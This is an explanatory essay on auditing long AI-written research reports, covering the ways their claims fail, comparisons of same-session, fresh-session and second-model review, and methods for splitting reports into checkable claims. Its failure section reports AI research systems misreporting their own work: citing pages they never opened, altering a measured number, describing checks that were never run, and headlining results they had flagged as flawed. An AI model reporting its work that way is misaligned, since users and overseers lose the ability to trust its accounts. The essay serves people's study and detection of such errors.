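# Auditing Long AI-Written Research Reports for Unsupported Claims

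## What a long AI-written report contains and how its claims fail

A long AI-written research report runs to many pages and is researched and drafted by a language model, often from a single question and with little human help. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer systems that write such reports, mostly under the name "deep research". The reports look like an analyst's work, with tables, computed figures, conclusions and sometimes hundreds of cited statements. Auditing a report means testing those statements against the evidence that should support them. Auditors rarely have an answer key. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems in *CompareDR* and point out that two systems can both answer a question adequately with different sources, assumptions and conclusions.

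### From question to report

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most of these systems share. A planning step breaks the question into sub-tasks, an execution step searches, opens pages or runs code, and a synthesis step writes the text. In many systems, a review step then reads the draft. When the model answers, it can use only the text it has been given, called its context. A run that opens hundreds of pages will exceed the context's size limit, so the system keeps notes, drops most of the originals and writes the report largely from the notes.

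*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific that gives an idea of the scale. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten literature search and data analysis tasks. It adds a summary of each result to a shared store of notes, which it uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code before writing three or four reports.

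An AI system can lose track of details during a long run. The AI Scientist, an earlier system from Sakana AI, planned to run a test under several settings. Later edits to its code left only one setting in use, but the finished paper still described the broader test. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the system's limited context, since the plan came at the start of a long run and was no longer accessible when the code changed. That explanation is plausible for this one case, but nobody seems to have tested it by rerunning the system with a better memory.

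Some reports rest on published sources, and anyone with access can open the cited page. Others present experiments or data analyses that the system ran itself, and their evidence is code, logs and result files that a reader may never receive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working research systems, most of them for computing research. The developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

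Plenty of reports mix the two, and so does the example that will serve throughout. It is invented. A government asks an AI system whether a home-insulation subsidy worked, and supplies a dataset of gas-meter readings. The system returns 60 pages with the headline that the subsidy cut gas use by 12%. The invented report makes 400 claims:

| Kind of claim | Number | Invented example | Where the evidence should be |
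| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cites a source | 240 | The subsidy paid half the cost of loft insulation | The cited page |
| Gives a number computed from the supplied dataset | 100 | Mean gas use in subsidised homes fell by 12% | The dataset, the code and the result files |
| Draws an inference | 40 | The fall came from the subsidy and not from a mild winter | The other claims on which it rests |
| Says what the system did | 20 | The analysis left out homes with under ten months of readings | The code and logs of the run |

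Some kinds of claim are right more often than others, at least in the one small study that separates them. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. Kosmos's developer ran the study. The percentages fit totals of 55, 28 and 19 statements, so the low figure for interpretation is probably based on only 19.

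### Claims and support

A claim is a statement in the report that a reader can check on its own after filling in its pronouns, dates and conditions. For example, "It fell again the next winter" becomes checkable when rewritten as "Mean gas use in subsidised homes was lower in the winter of 2024–25 than in the winter before."

A claim is supported if the cited source, the data or the recorded work bears it out, and unsupported otherwise. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives a working definition for cited claims in its instructions to a judge model: a claim scores 1 if the cited page supports its facts, and 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves them unverifiable.

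A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. Suppose the invented report correctly says that the subsidy opened in March, but cites a ministry press release that gives no date. A source can also support a false claim, as it would if the report said that 30,000 homes took part and cited a newspaper article that had misprinted 13,000 as 30,000.

Published error rates are easy to misread for this reason. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured support by comparing each cited claim with the linked page, and the best model tested reached 76.8%. The Kosmos study reports a similar overall figure, 79.4%, but it measured accuracy. Its scientists worked without the cited papers and the original code and looked for their own evidence, so a true statement with a useless citation would have passed. CompareDR's checking procedure tests support first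 by opening the cited links, and searches more widely only if it needs to.

### Seven ways a claim fails

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest record of such failures in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers and existing benchmark problems into 100 research tasks and gave them to eight systems, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge read each report together with the code, logs and data behind it, and marked which of 45 failure patterns it found. The study's percentages are shares of runs rather than claims, so 60% means that the judge found the pattern in 60% of the runs.

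Sometimes the source does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. In a milder variant, the system cites a plausible address that it never opened. In a run on companies' sustainability ratings, Fei and colleagues found a Volkswagen page listed as the "primary source" for a set of ratings. The log contained no visit to that address, only failed attempts to open similar ones.

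More often, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models. For the frontier models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases. Some of that gap may come from the method, because their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the writer may have meant it only for the last one. The mismatch can also be small. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report that explained a training method correctly and linked to the right paper, but credited the method to a "Kulkarni" who is not among the paper's authors.

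Rasheed and colleagues trace such mismatches to search tools that rank pages by similarity of topic, since a paper that refutes a treatment matches the query about as closely as one that supports it. This explains how the search returns the wrong paper, but it explains less well why a model that has the paper's text cites it for the opposite claim.

A report can attach a real number to the wrong result. In the invented report, 12% might be the fall measured in homes with new loft insulation, while the headline gives it for all subsidised homes. Searching the result files for "12" would not expose the error, because the number is there. A report can also give a number that no run produced. One of Fei and colleagues' systems reported an energy use of 596 picojoules for a neural network after removing half of its connections. The result file lists 1,191.4, the same as for the full network, and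 the system had halved that figure when it wrote the text.

A wrong calculation or method is harder to detect because the report matches every file. One system counted a factor of six twice when computing an experiment's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect). It reported 23%, where the standard formula gives roughly 8–14%, and then described the power analysis in its self-review as the most publishable part. In another run, the arithmetic was correct but the comparison was unfair. A simple forecasting model beat a neural network about eightfold, but only the simple model had received the previous hours' readings, which were the best predictor.

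Some reports describe a step that the system never did. For example, a report on two historical texts described a robustness check that catalogued 30 remarks in one text and 14 in the other, but the code contains no such catalogue. An automatic grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the run full marks. Fei and colleagues' judge found a mismatch between the stated method and the code in 72.1% of runs.

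The judge also found conclusions that went beyond their evidence in 77.5% of runs. One report claimed a 9.8-fold improvement in an image detector whose score had risen from 0.015 to 0.150, on a scale where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. Similarly, the AI Scientist claimed better training efficiency for a method that, according to Rasheed and colleagues, improved accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer.

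Last, a report can leave out contrary evidence or put it where few people will read it. One system compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network that had barely learned. The system called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, but still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. In 82.5% of runs, the judge found a serious flaw that the system had identified but not corrected, which was the most common pattern.

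These rates need careful reading because the tasks are hard, most have no score that a system could use to check its progress, and Fei and colleagues call their frequencies indicative. Other collections of reports also show a different mix of failures. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports built from published sources into 14 classes. Fabricated content was the largest class, at 18.95% of all failures, while invented evidence comes to only about 5% in Fei and colleagues' runs. The gap is hard to interpret because Fei and colleagues used newer models and tasks that involve more computing, and the two groups define the category differently.

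The strongest systems invented evidence much less often, but all eight made other kinds of unsupported claims at nearly the same rate. The judge found made-up results in 3 of 100 runs for the two best systems on this measure and in 36 of 100 for the worst. If this pattern holds for later models, auditors will spend a smaller share of their work on fake references and a larger share on real evidence that doesn't support the claim.

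### The checks, and how to score them

A session is one continuous exchange with a model, in which it can see everything said and done so far (or, once the context has filled up, whatever notes remain). A fresh session is a new one that holds nothing from the session that produced the report. The checker is the model, program or person that carries out a check. Six checks are available:

- In a same-session review, the session that wrote the report reads it again and looks for errors.
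- In a fresh-session review, a fresh session reads the finished report and looks for errors.
- A source check tests whether a cited source exists and says what the claim says.
- Tracing means finding the result file and the run from which a reported number came.
- In a re-derivation, a fresh session works out a result from the question and the evidence, without seeing the report's answer.
- A replication repeats the work itself, by running the code or experiment again or by testing the finding on new data.

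To compare checkers one has to count their hits and misses. Suppose a checker reads 100 claims, 10 of which contain real errors. It flags 12 claims, and 8 of those flags are right. Its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is 8/10 or 80%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, is 8/12 or 67%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 73%

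The harmonic mean stays near the lower of precision and recall, so a checker gains little by flagging everything. If it flagged all 100 claims, recall would be 100%, but precision would be 10% and F1 only 18%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that the checker flags, here 4 of 90, or 4.4%. Even at this low rate, a third of the flags are wrong, because sound claims outnumber errors nine to one.

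Fei and colleagues tested their own judge this way, against human experts' labels on 50 runs. A model that read only the transcript of each run, in a single pass, had 63.5% recall and 70.2% precision (F1 66.7%). Their judge, which could open the files and run code, had 80.7% recall and 85.4% precision (F1 83.0%), so it still missed about one in five of the failures the experts marked. They attribute the improvement to the files, but their judge also followed a fixed rubric and could take many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the files.

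## Choosing who checks: the same session, a fresh session or a different model

The easiest way to check a report is to ask the session that wrote it to look for mistakes, because it already has much of the evidence in its context. Early results were discouraging, though. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

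Agents can now get outside feedback by running tests. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed ten agents through command-line tasks. The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. The researchers replayed each run up to that point and scored the solution with the task's official grader. The agents' own checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. That figure is low partly because the tasks were hard; the study's averages imply that roughly two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. The researchers did not give the same solutions to a fresh session, so the study doesn't show whether another reviewer would have caught more.

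### What the writing session brings to its own review

When the session that wrote a report also reviews it, its earlier conclusions are still in its context. Telling it to set them aside may do little. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested such instructions on seven small open-weight models, using 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks. A simulated user argued for the same wrong answer over several turns, and a further message then tried to undo the effect. The study measured how much more probability the model still gave the wrong answer than it did in a conversation where nobody had argued for it.

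Telling the model to ignore the earlier turns restored normal behaviour in 2 of the 14 model-benchmark combinations, and asking it to verify its answer did so in 3. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting the argument worked in all 14. In the five worst-affected combinations, removing the stronger turns cut the extra probability from 0.46 to 0.28, but it reached zero only when the last of them was gone.

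The analogy with a research report is loose because a research system usually has only its own earlier conclusions, with no user pressing it towards a wrong answer. The test conversations contained both the user's pressure and the model's replies, and Shnaidman could not separate their effects. When the wrong answer appeared in the context without a user pushing for it, the extra probability was 0.05–0.17, compared with 0.30 when a user pushed. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a prompt that tells the writing session to forget its conclusions and review the report objectively.

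A long context can also make a model check less, even if nothing in the context is misleading. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad maths problems. All five reasoning models they tested wrote less working before their final answer and got fewer answers right. The average working of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 24,180 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. In a closer analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, the working before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, while the working after it, where a model would normally recheck, shrank by 36%.

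The researchers then tested whether the context itself was making the model stop. They took nearly finished reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model generate 64 new ones. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front, 46% of the traces finished within those 64 tokens, compared with 21% without it. The reasoning before the cut was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the context. Words that often begin a recheck, such as "wait" and "but", were also rarer with the irrelevant text.

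Forcing the model to recheck helped, but it helped more when the irrelevant text was removed. Google's Gemma 4 31B reached 68.3% after a forced recheck with the Shakespeare text still in context and 71.8% without it. A report's working history is more useful than Shakespeare because it may include the page a claim cites. This experiment measures a drawback of long context, not whether the benefits outweigh it. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems, so I expect the drawback to matter more when checking a statistical method than when checking a date.

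Models also seem to treat text differently when it appears as their own. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which a model fails to correct an error in its own output but corrects the same error when it arrives as outside input. Song reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% across 14 open models. None of them was a reasoning model, so the figure may not apply to the systems that write research reports now.

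A label saying who produced a piece of work can change how a model rates it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models pick sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate the sets on a seven-point scale. On average, a set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it the judge's own than when the prompt credited another language model, regardless of who had actually picked it. Without labels, the preference for a model's own sets disappeared once the researchers controlled for set quality and judge severity and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets.

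The effect was smaller for research proposals, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for the overall score, and judges rated a proposal as slightly less feasible when it was labelled as their own. The judges rated quality and were not asked to find errors, so the study doesn't show whether a reviewer that believes it is reading another model's work would catch more mistakes or only raise more false alarms.

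### Song's experiment

Song compared same-session and fresh-session review directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Separate sessions of the same model then planted five errors in each text, 150 in all. One error made a calendar function count Saturdays as working days, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

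The same model reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors by location and wording.

| Review | What the reviewer had in its context | F1 in runs 1 / 2 / 3 | Mean F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | The text only | 37.2 / 25.0 / 23.7% | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Same session, one review | The whole writing conversation | 25.7 / 28.6% / excluded | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
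| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the text | 23.8 / 20.8 / 26.9% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Same session, second review | The writing conversation and the first review | 18.7 / 22.5 / 23.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The fresh session beat the second same-session review by 6.9 points. A gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds of review were equally good (p=0.004, corrected for three comparisons). The fresh session's lead over a single same-session review was 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance (p=0.26).

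Even the larger gap is hard to interpret. According to the prompts that Song published later, the model was asked in the second same-session review to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. Song scored this second list separately from the first, so a model that followed the instruction would lose credit for errors it had already reported. Pooling both lists gives a fairer comparison. In run 1, the two same-session reviews together matched 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh-session reviews matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs are paired. Song did not test this difference, and on these numbers I doubt that a fresh session has a clear advantage for a second review.

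The design could also hide a real advantage of fresh sessions. Separate sessions planted the errors, so the writing session was not reviewing mistakes it had reached through its own reasoning. In a real report the errors come from the session's own work, where its review would probably be weakest. The program may also have given the fresh-session reviews too little credit, because many of them were in English and it compared findings with error descriptions in Korean.

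### What the second version withdrew

The first version of Song's paper made a much stronger claim, that fresh-session review beat all three alternatives and ranked first in every run. But Song had tested only run 1, and the fresh session ranked first only in that run.

Song found a more serious problem when reusing the records for a later study. In the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Version 2 excludes the run because nobody could confirm that the descriptions were the model's real output. The run also had the lowest F1 of any same-session review run, at 19.4%. Including it would make the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review statistically significant (p=0.043). The other Claude runs also have no raw output to check them against, so Song calls them unverified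 rather than clean.

Version 2 also removes two figures that version 1 had attributed to Tsui's paper, which does not contain them. Fresh sessions had reviewed the draft of version 1. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the results tables. A later one, asked to check the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of 15 entries. The two figures still reached the published version. A reviewer can find inconsistent numbers using only the draft, but needs the cited paper to check whether a figure appears in it.

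A clean result from one fresh-session review is weak evidence that a report is sound, because the fresh session found only about 27% of the planted errors. Suppose that 40 of the 400 claims in the invented insulation report were wrong. At Song's rates, a fresh-session review would flag about 34 claims, 11 of them correctly, and miss 29 errors. Real reports may give quite different numbers. A newer model may find more errors, the matching program is crude, and Song counted a correctly identified flaw as a false alarm if nobody had planted it.

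### More rounds and a second model

If one review misses so much, the obvious remedy is another. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same 30 texts and gave the reviewer a second round in a new session. In one variant, the first reviewer asked questions, another session answered them as the author, and the second reviewer saw the exchange. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose by 62%, from 5.2 to 8.5 per text, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. (Song's later summary says that recall did not improve, which contradicts these figures.)

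The baseline of 0.376 is an average over three runs of new sessions, scored with a revised matching program. It is not the similar figure of 37.2% from the favourable first run of the earlier experiment. Song says the rise from 28.6% came from the revised program, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the new reviews also listed 9.3 findings per text, up from 4.5, and a matching program does not change how many findings a reviewer lists. Absolute scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

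A second review done without access to the first had the lowest F1 (0.263), although the pooled list had the highest recall, at 62%. F1 dropped partly because Song counted repeated findings against precision. Even without the repeats, precision falls from about 34% to 24%, based on the study's averages. Song concludes that one round is best. An auditor who cares more about missed errors than about time spent on false alarms could reasonably disagree, but in the variant with questions and answers, the second round added about nine false alarms for every new error found.

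In a pilot test, the exchange also led some reviewers to criticise the author's answers instead of the text. In one case, three of four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to stick to the text reduced false alarms only slightly.

Changing the model looks more promising. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside reviewers. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 for a single review (32.3%), but its lead over a fresh session of Claude (28.6%) was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing in the writing session.

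The difference was larger when two reviews were combined. One fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%, p=0.006). These figures come from the best pairing of runs for each combination. The worst pairings matched 44.7% and 30.0%, so the rates are uncertain, but the gap is 14 to 15 percentage points in both cases.

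The benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a *different* model. In the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 76 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a gap that could be chance. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. It could therefore have had access to the answer key, although none of its findings mentions one.

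Evidence from other material is mixed. On public data from an older benchmark of errors in model answers, Song found no detectable gain from mixing models. In a small test on 12 news articles with 43 known errors, GPT-5.4 found 77% of the errors across three pooled reviews, and Claude found 56% across three. However, at most 16% of any reviewer's flags were correct.

All three of Song's studies are single-author preprints without formal peer review, and they reuse the same 30 texts. The second has not been revised and still cites the first study's original results, which version 2 of that study narrowed. Song is unusually open about the studies' faults, and I would treat all three as one small experiment.

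### Choosing in practice

I would start with a fresh session, even though the direct evidence for it is thin. It costs little, and it removes the old conclusions and the long history at once. The prompt should leave out the writing conversation, any defence of the report by its author, and any mention of who wrote it. Earlier reviews are also better left out, since a reviewer that sees them may start reviewing the discussion. (A re-derivation goes further and withholds the report's answer too.)

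The reviewer should still get the evidence. When Shnaidman left the misleading conversation in place but added trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. That evidence came from the benchmark's answer key, so the gain is an upper limit, but it suggests that a reviewer with good evidence can judge correctly despite a misleading conversation. A fresh session with no evidence can only judge whether the report sounds right. For the invented report, my first choice would be a fresh session with the gas-meter data. If that weren't possible, I would rather have the writing session reopen the data than have a fresh session read the 60 pages without it.

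The case for withholding the original request is less clear. Claude's fresh sessions scored higher without it (28.6% against 23.8%), but the difference narrowly missed significance. GPT-5.4's average was about the same either way, but without the request its F1 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code and rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Claude did better on code without the request, so GPT-5.4's drop doesn't show that reviewers in general need the requirements to judge code. The code and script figures each come from ten texts, and Song did not test those differences for significance.

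A reviewer that hasn't seen the request cannot tell whether a research report answers the question that was asked. If the government had asked about all subsidised homes and the invented report had analysed only those with new loft insulation, the report could still be accurate and consistent throughout. A sensible compromise is to have one session review the report without the request and another compare the report with the request, looking only for gaps of this kind. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

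A second model is worth paying for when a missed error would be serious and the second model is at least as capable as the first. If one outside model is clearly the strongest reviewer available, running it twice may do nearly as well as pairing it with another model. A weak model chosen only for being different is probably a waste of money. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of 150 planted errors, missing 65. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found to just 58.0%, so extra models soon add too little to justify their cost.

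Someone also has to sort the extra flags. A keyword search attributed 9% of the outside models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and most of these flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. An auditor should expect the same when a report covers events more recent than the reviewer's training data. In the invented report, I would use the second model to check the 12% headline and the inferences behind it, and give it the data and code. For the 240 cited claims, I would first open the cited pages.

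## Splitting the report into claims and deciding which to check

An audit starts with a list of the report's claims, which someone has to extract from the text before checking any cited pages. In the invented insulation report, the 400 claims are not numbered. A sentence may contain several of them, and the conditions that limit a claim may be pages away from it.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual way of checking AI-written text piece by piece. They had three AI systems write short biographies, which human annotators split into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators compared each fact with Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58.3%. Their sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported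 and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would often have been partly wrong.

### From one sentence to five entries

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a newer method from Microsoft Research called Claimify. A language model goes through a text sentence by sentence. It drops whatever nobody could verify, uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguous wording, and splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own. An auditor can follow the same steps by hand. Suppose that page 31 of the invented report contains this sentence, with a citation to the ministry's impact assessment:

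> Encouragingly, it cut their gas use by 12% in the second winter after adjusting for temperature, well above the 8% the ministry had forecast, which shows that the scheme pays for itself.

"Encouragingly" is an opinion, so the auditor can drop it from the claims to check. "Pays for itself" stays on the list because anyone with the costs and savings could test it, even though it also sounds like an opinion.

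The next step is to resolve the references. "It" is the subsidy, "their" refers to the subsidised homes, and the second winter is 2024–25. The 12% fall also needs a baseline, because it could be relative to the same homes' earlier use or to homes without a subsidy. According to the methods section, the comparison is with the same homes in the last winter before the subsidy. If the text had left this unclear, Claimify would have dropped the whole sentence, including its clear parts. An auditor should keep the sentence and record the ambiguity as a finding, because a government can't do much with a 12% fall from an unknown baseline.

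The auditor also has to keep the qualifiers. Two are in the sentence (the winter and the temperature adjustment), and a third, the exclusion of homes with under ten months of readings, is in the methods section. Marking any words the auditor adds, as Claimify does with brackets, helps a checker tell them from the report's own. Added context can also put too much into a claim, making it harder to see which part is wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found this problem in 1.7–9.6% of the claims to which its methods had added context.

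After splitting, the list has five new entries. The number before the dot is the page, and italics mark added words.

| No. | Claim | Evidence the report names | Type | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31.1 | Mean gas use in subsidised homes *with at least ten months of readings* was 12% lower in the winter *of 2024–25* than *in the last winter before the subsidy*, after adjusting for temperature | Supplied dataset | Computed number | The exclusion rule and the temperature adjustment |
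| 31.2 | The subsidy caused that fall | None | Inference | 31.1 |
| 31.3 | The ministry had forecast a fall of 8% | Impact assessment | Cites a source | – |
| 31.4 | The fall was larger than the ministry had forecast *for the same homes and winter* | None | Inference | 31.1, 31.3 |
| 31.5 | The subsidy saves more money than it costs | None | Inference | 31.2 and the cost figures |

If a factual claim has no citation, its evidence cell stays empty for now, because finding the source is a separate job.

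Some researchers already publish such lists with their own work. The code repository for *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, includes a registry of scientific claims. Each entry has an identifier, the figures, numbers and code behind the claim, and links to the claims it depends on.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives four rules for testing a claim: the text must support it, and it must state one thing, make sense alone, and be about the world rather than the source. An auditor should apply the last rule loosely, since 20 claims in the invented report describe what the system itself did.

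### Where to cut

Suppose the auditor splits entry 31.1 further, into "gas use fell by 12%" and "the figure is adjusted for temperature". The first part then omits the adjustment. If the adjusted fall was 12% but the unadjusted fall was 15%, a checker might reject a correct claim. If the unadjusted fall was 12% and the adjusted fall only 7%, a checker would find 12% in the results and accept a wrong claim.

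*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. An older method splits off the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without its qualifiers. A checker could then reject that claim after looking up a total that includes the overseas departments.

Leaving the page 31 sentence whole causes the opposite problem. A checker could find the 12% in the result file and the 8% in the impact assessment, then pass the sentence even though nothing supports "pays for itself". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a recurring error of its system, which accepted some multi-part statements when the evidence supported only one part. A strict checker would reject the whole sentence, including the correct 12%, because the forecast was misquoted.

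Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping the core statement together with its conditions and having the checker mark which part is wrong. They tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their main model, scoring the parts separately gave an average error of 0.082 against human scores, compared with 0.092 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. The gain is modest, but the method is easy to copy. For entry 31.1, an auditor can give one verdict for the 12% and one for each condition.

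Splitting does not always make checking more accurate. Liu and colleagues also gave models short claims together with the relevant evidence, and judging each claim whole worked best. Whole-claim judging had an F1 of 86.2% with one model, against 85.9% for TriQua, and 87.6% with another, against 83.5% for TriQua. TriQua rejected too many sound claims because it failed a whole claim if any part was rejected. They cite *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) for a similar result with strong checkers, where splitting mistakes carried over into the verdicts.

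*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into parts improved accuracy only when each part came with evidence chosen for that part. Giving every part the same evidence didn't help on some datasets and could make results worse. These experiments used individual claims, whereas a 60-page report has to be split because nobody could judge it whole. The results are still a good reason to record evidence claim by claim and to show the checker the original sentence next to each entry.

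Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be split until one of the claims is "California exists". A workable rule is to stop once no part of a claim, apart from its conditions, could reasonably get a different verdict from the rest.

### How much a model gets wrong when it writes the list

Most auditors will have a model list the claims. Metropolitansky and Larson judge such lists by three criteria. Entailment means that the claims must be true if the text is true. Coverage means that the list includes the verifiable content and leaves out the rest. Decontextualization means that a claim can omit context only if the omission doesn't affect the check. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well on its own. But if he said it in a podcast about electric vehicles,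 a checker might find him opposing regulation of something else and wrongly call the claim false.

They compared Claimify with three other extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout:

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable content captured | Claims with no harmful loss of context (Google search) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
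| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

Almost all the claims VeriScore extracted were faithful to the text, but it left out 44% of the verifiable content. An auditor who only checked each extracted claim against the text would miss these omissions. Claimify had the best balance of faithfulness and coverage but still missed about an eighth of the verifiable content. For roughly a fifth of its claims, restoring the full context changed the verdict or made the original evidence insufficient.

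The same two people designed the method and the test, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring, although their spot checks mostly agreed with it. GPT-4o is also an old model now. One weakness they admit may be harder to fix with a better model. A sentence such as "the unemployment rate decreased in California" has no date, so it contains no ambiguous phrase for Claimify to detect.

Hand checks suggest that extracting claims from short texts works well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the text, 13 that needed more context and three omissions. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, reports faults, most of them minor, in 11 of 120 passages. The small model in *MedRAGChecker* (2026) did worse. In 50 lists of medical claims, the researchers found 12 cases of splitting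 too finely, eight of splitting too coarsely and three of invented claims. Invented claims are a particular problem in an audit because they lead the auditor to fault the report for something it doesn't contain.

Finding claims seems harder in much longer documents. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 50 stock-market filings in which human annotators had marked 5,066 forward-looking claims. Every model's precision was below 18%, and recall ranged from 17.7% to 82.9%. The precision figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the models had to pick out one kind of statement from a huge text and the reference list kept only passages that at least two of three annotators had marked. The researchers also list inconsistent criteria for what counts as a claim among the causes of error.

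The uneven recall is more worrying. Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest recall, found 92% of the claims about market opportunity but only 58% of those about organisation and culture. If a model did the same with a research report, some kinds of claim would be underrepresented in the list and in any sample drawn from it. Extracting claims one page at a time, then having a fresh session mark every checkable statement missing from the list, is a sensible precaution. No published study appears to have tested this on long research reports.

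Even a complete list of a report's claims won't show what the report left out. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the claims of several AI research systems and asked AI auditors to find them. In one case, they removed a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change, although the evidence was still in the system's records. The auditor should therefore also ask which caveats should accompany each important number.

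### Working back from the headline

*DeepFact* (2026) calls it infeasible at scale to check every claim in such reports. Some claims in its pilot took hours to check, and even PhD-level annotators were slower and made more errors when a report fell slightly outside their speciality. At an optimistic 15 minutes each, checking the 400 claims in the invented report would take 100 hours.

Claims also differ in how much harm a mistake would do, but a score like FActScore gives every fact the same weight. If the 12% headline were the only error in the invented report, 399 of its 400 claims would pass and the report would score 99.75%.

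The auditor should start from the headline and identify the other claims that would force it to change if they were false, then do the same for each of those claims. The invented headline depends on entries 31.1 and 31.2. Entry 31.1 depends on the exclusion rule, the temperature adjustment and the cited weather records. Entry 31.2 holds only if nothing else, such as a sharp rise in gas prices, made these households use less gas. If the report never mentions prices, the auditor adds "gas prices did not cause the fall" to the list as an unstated premise.

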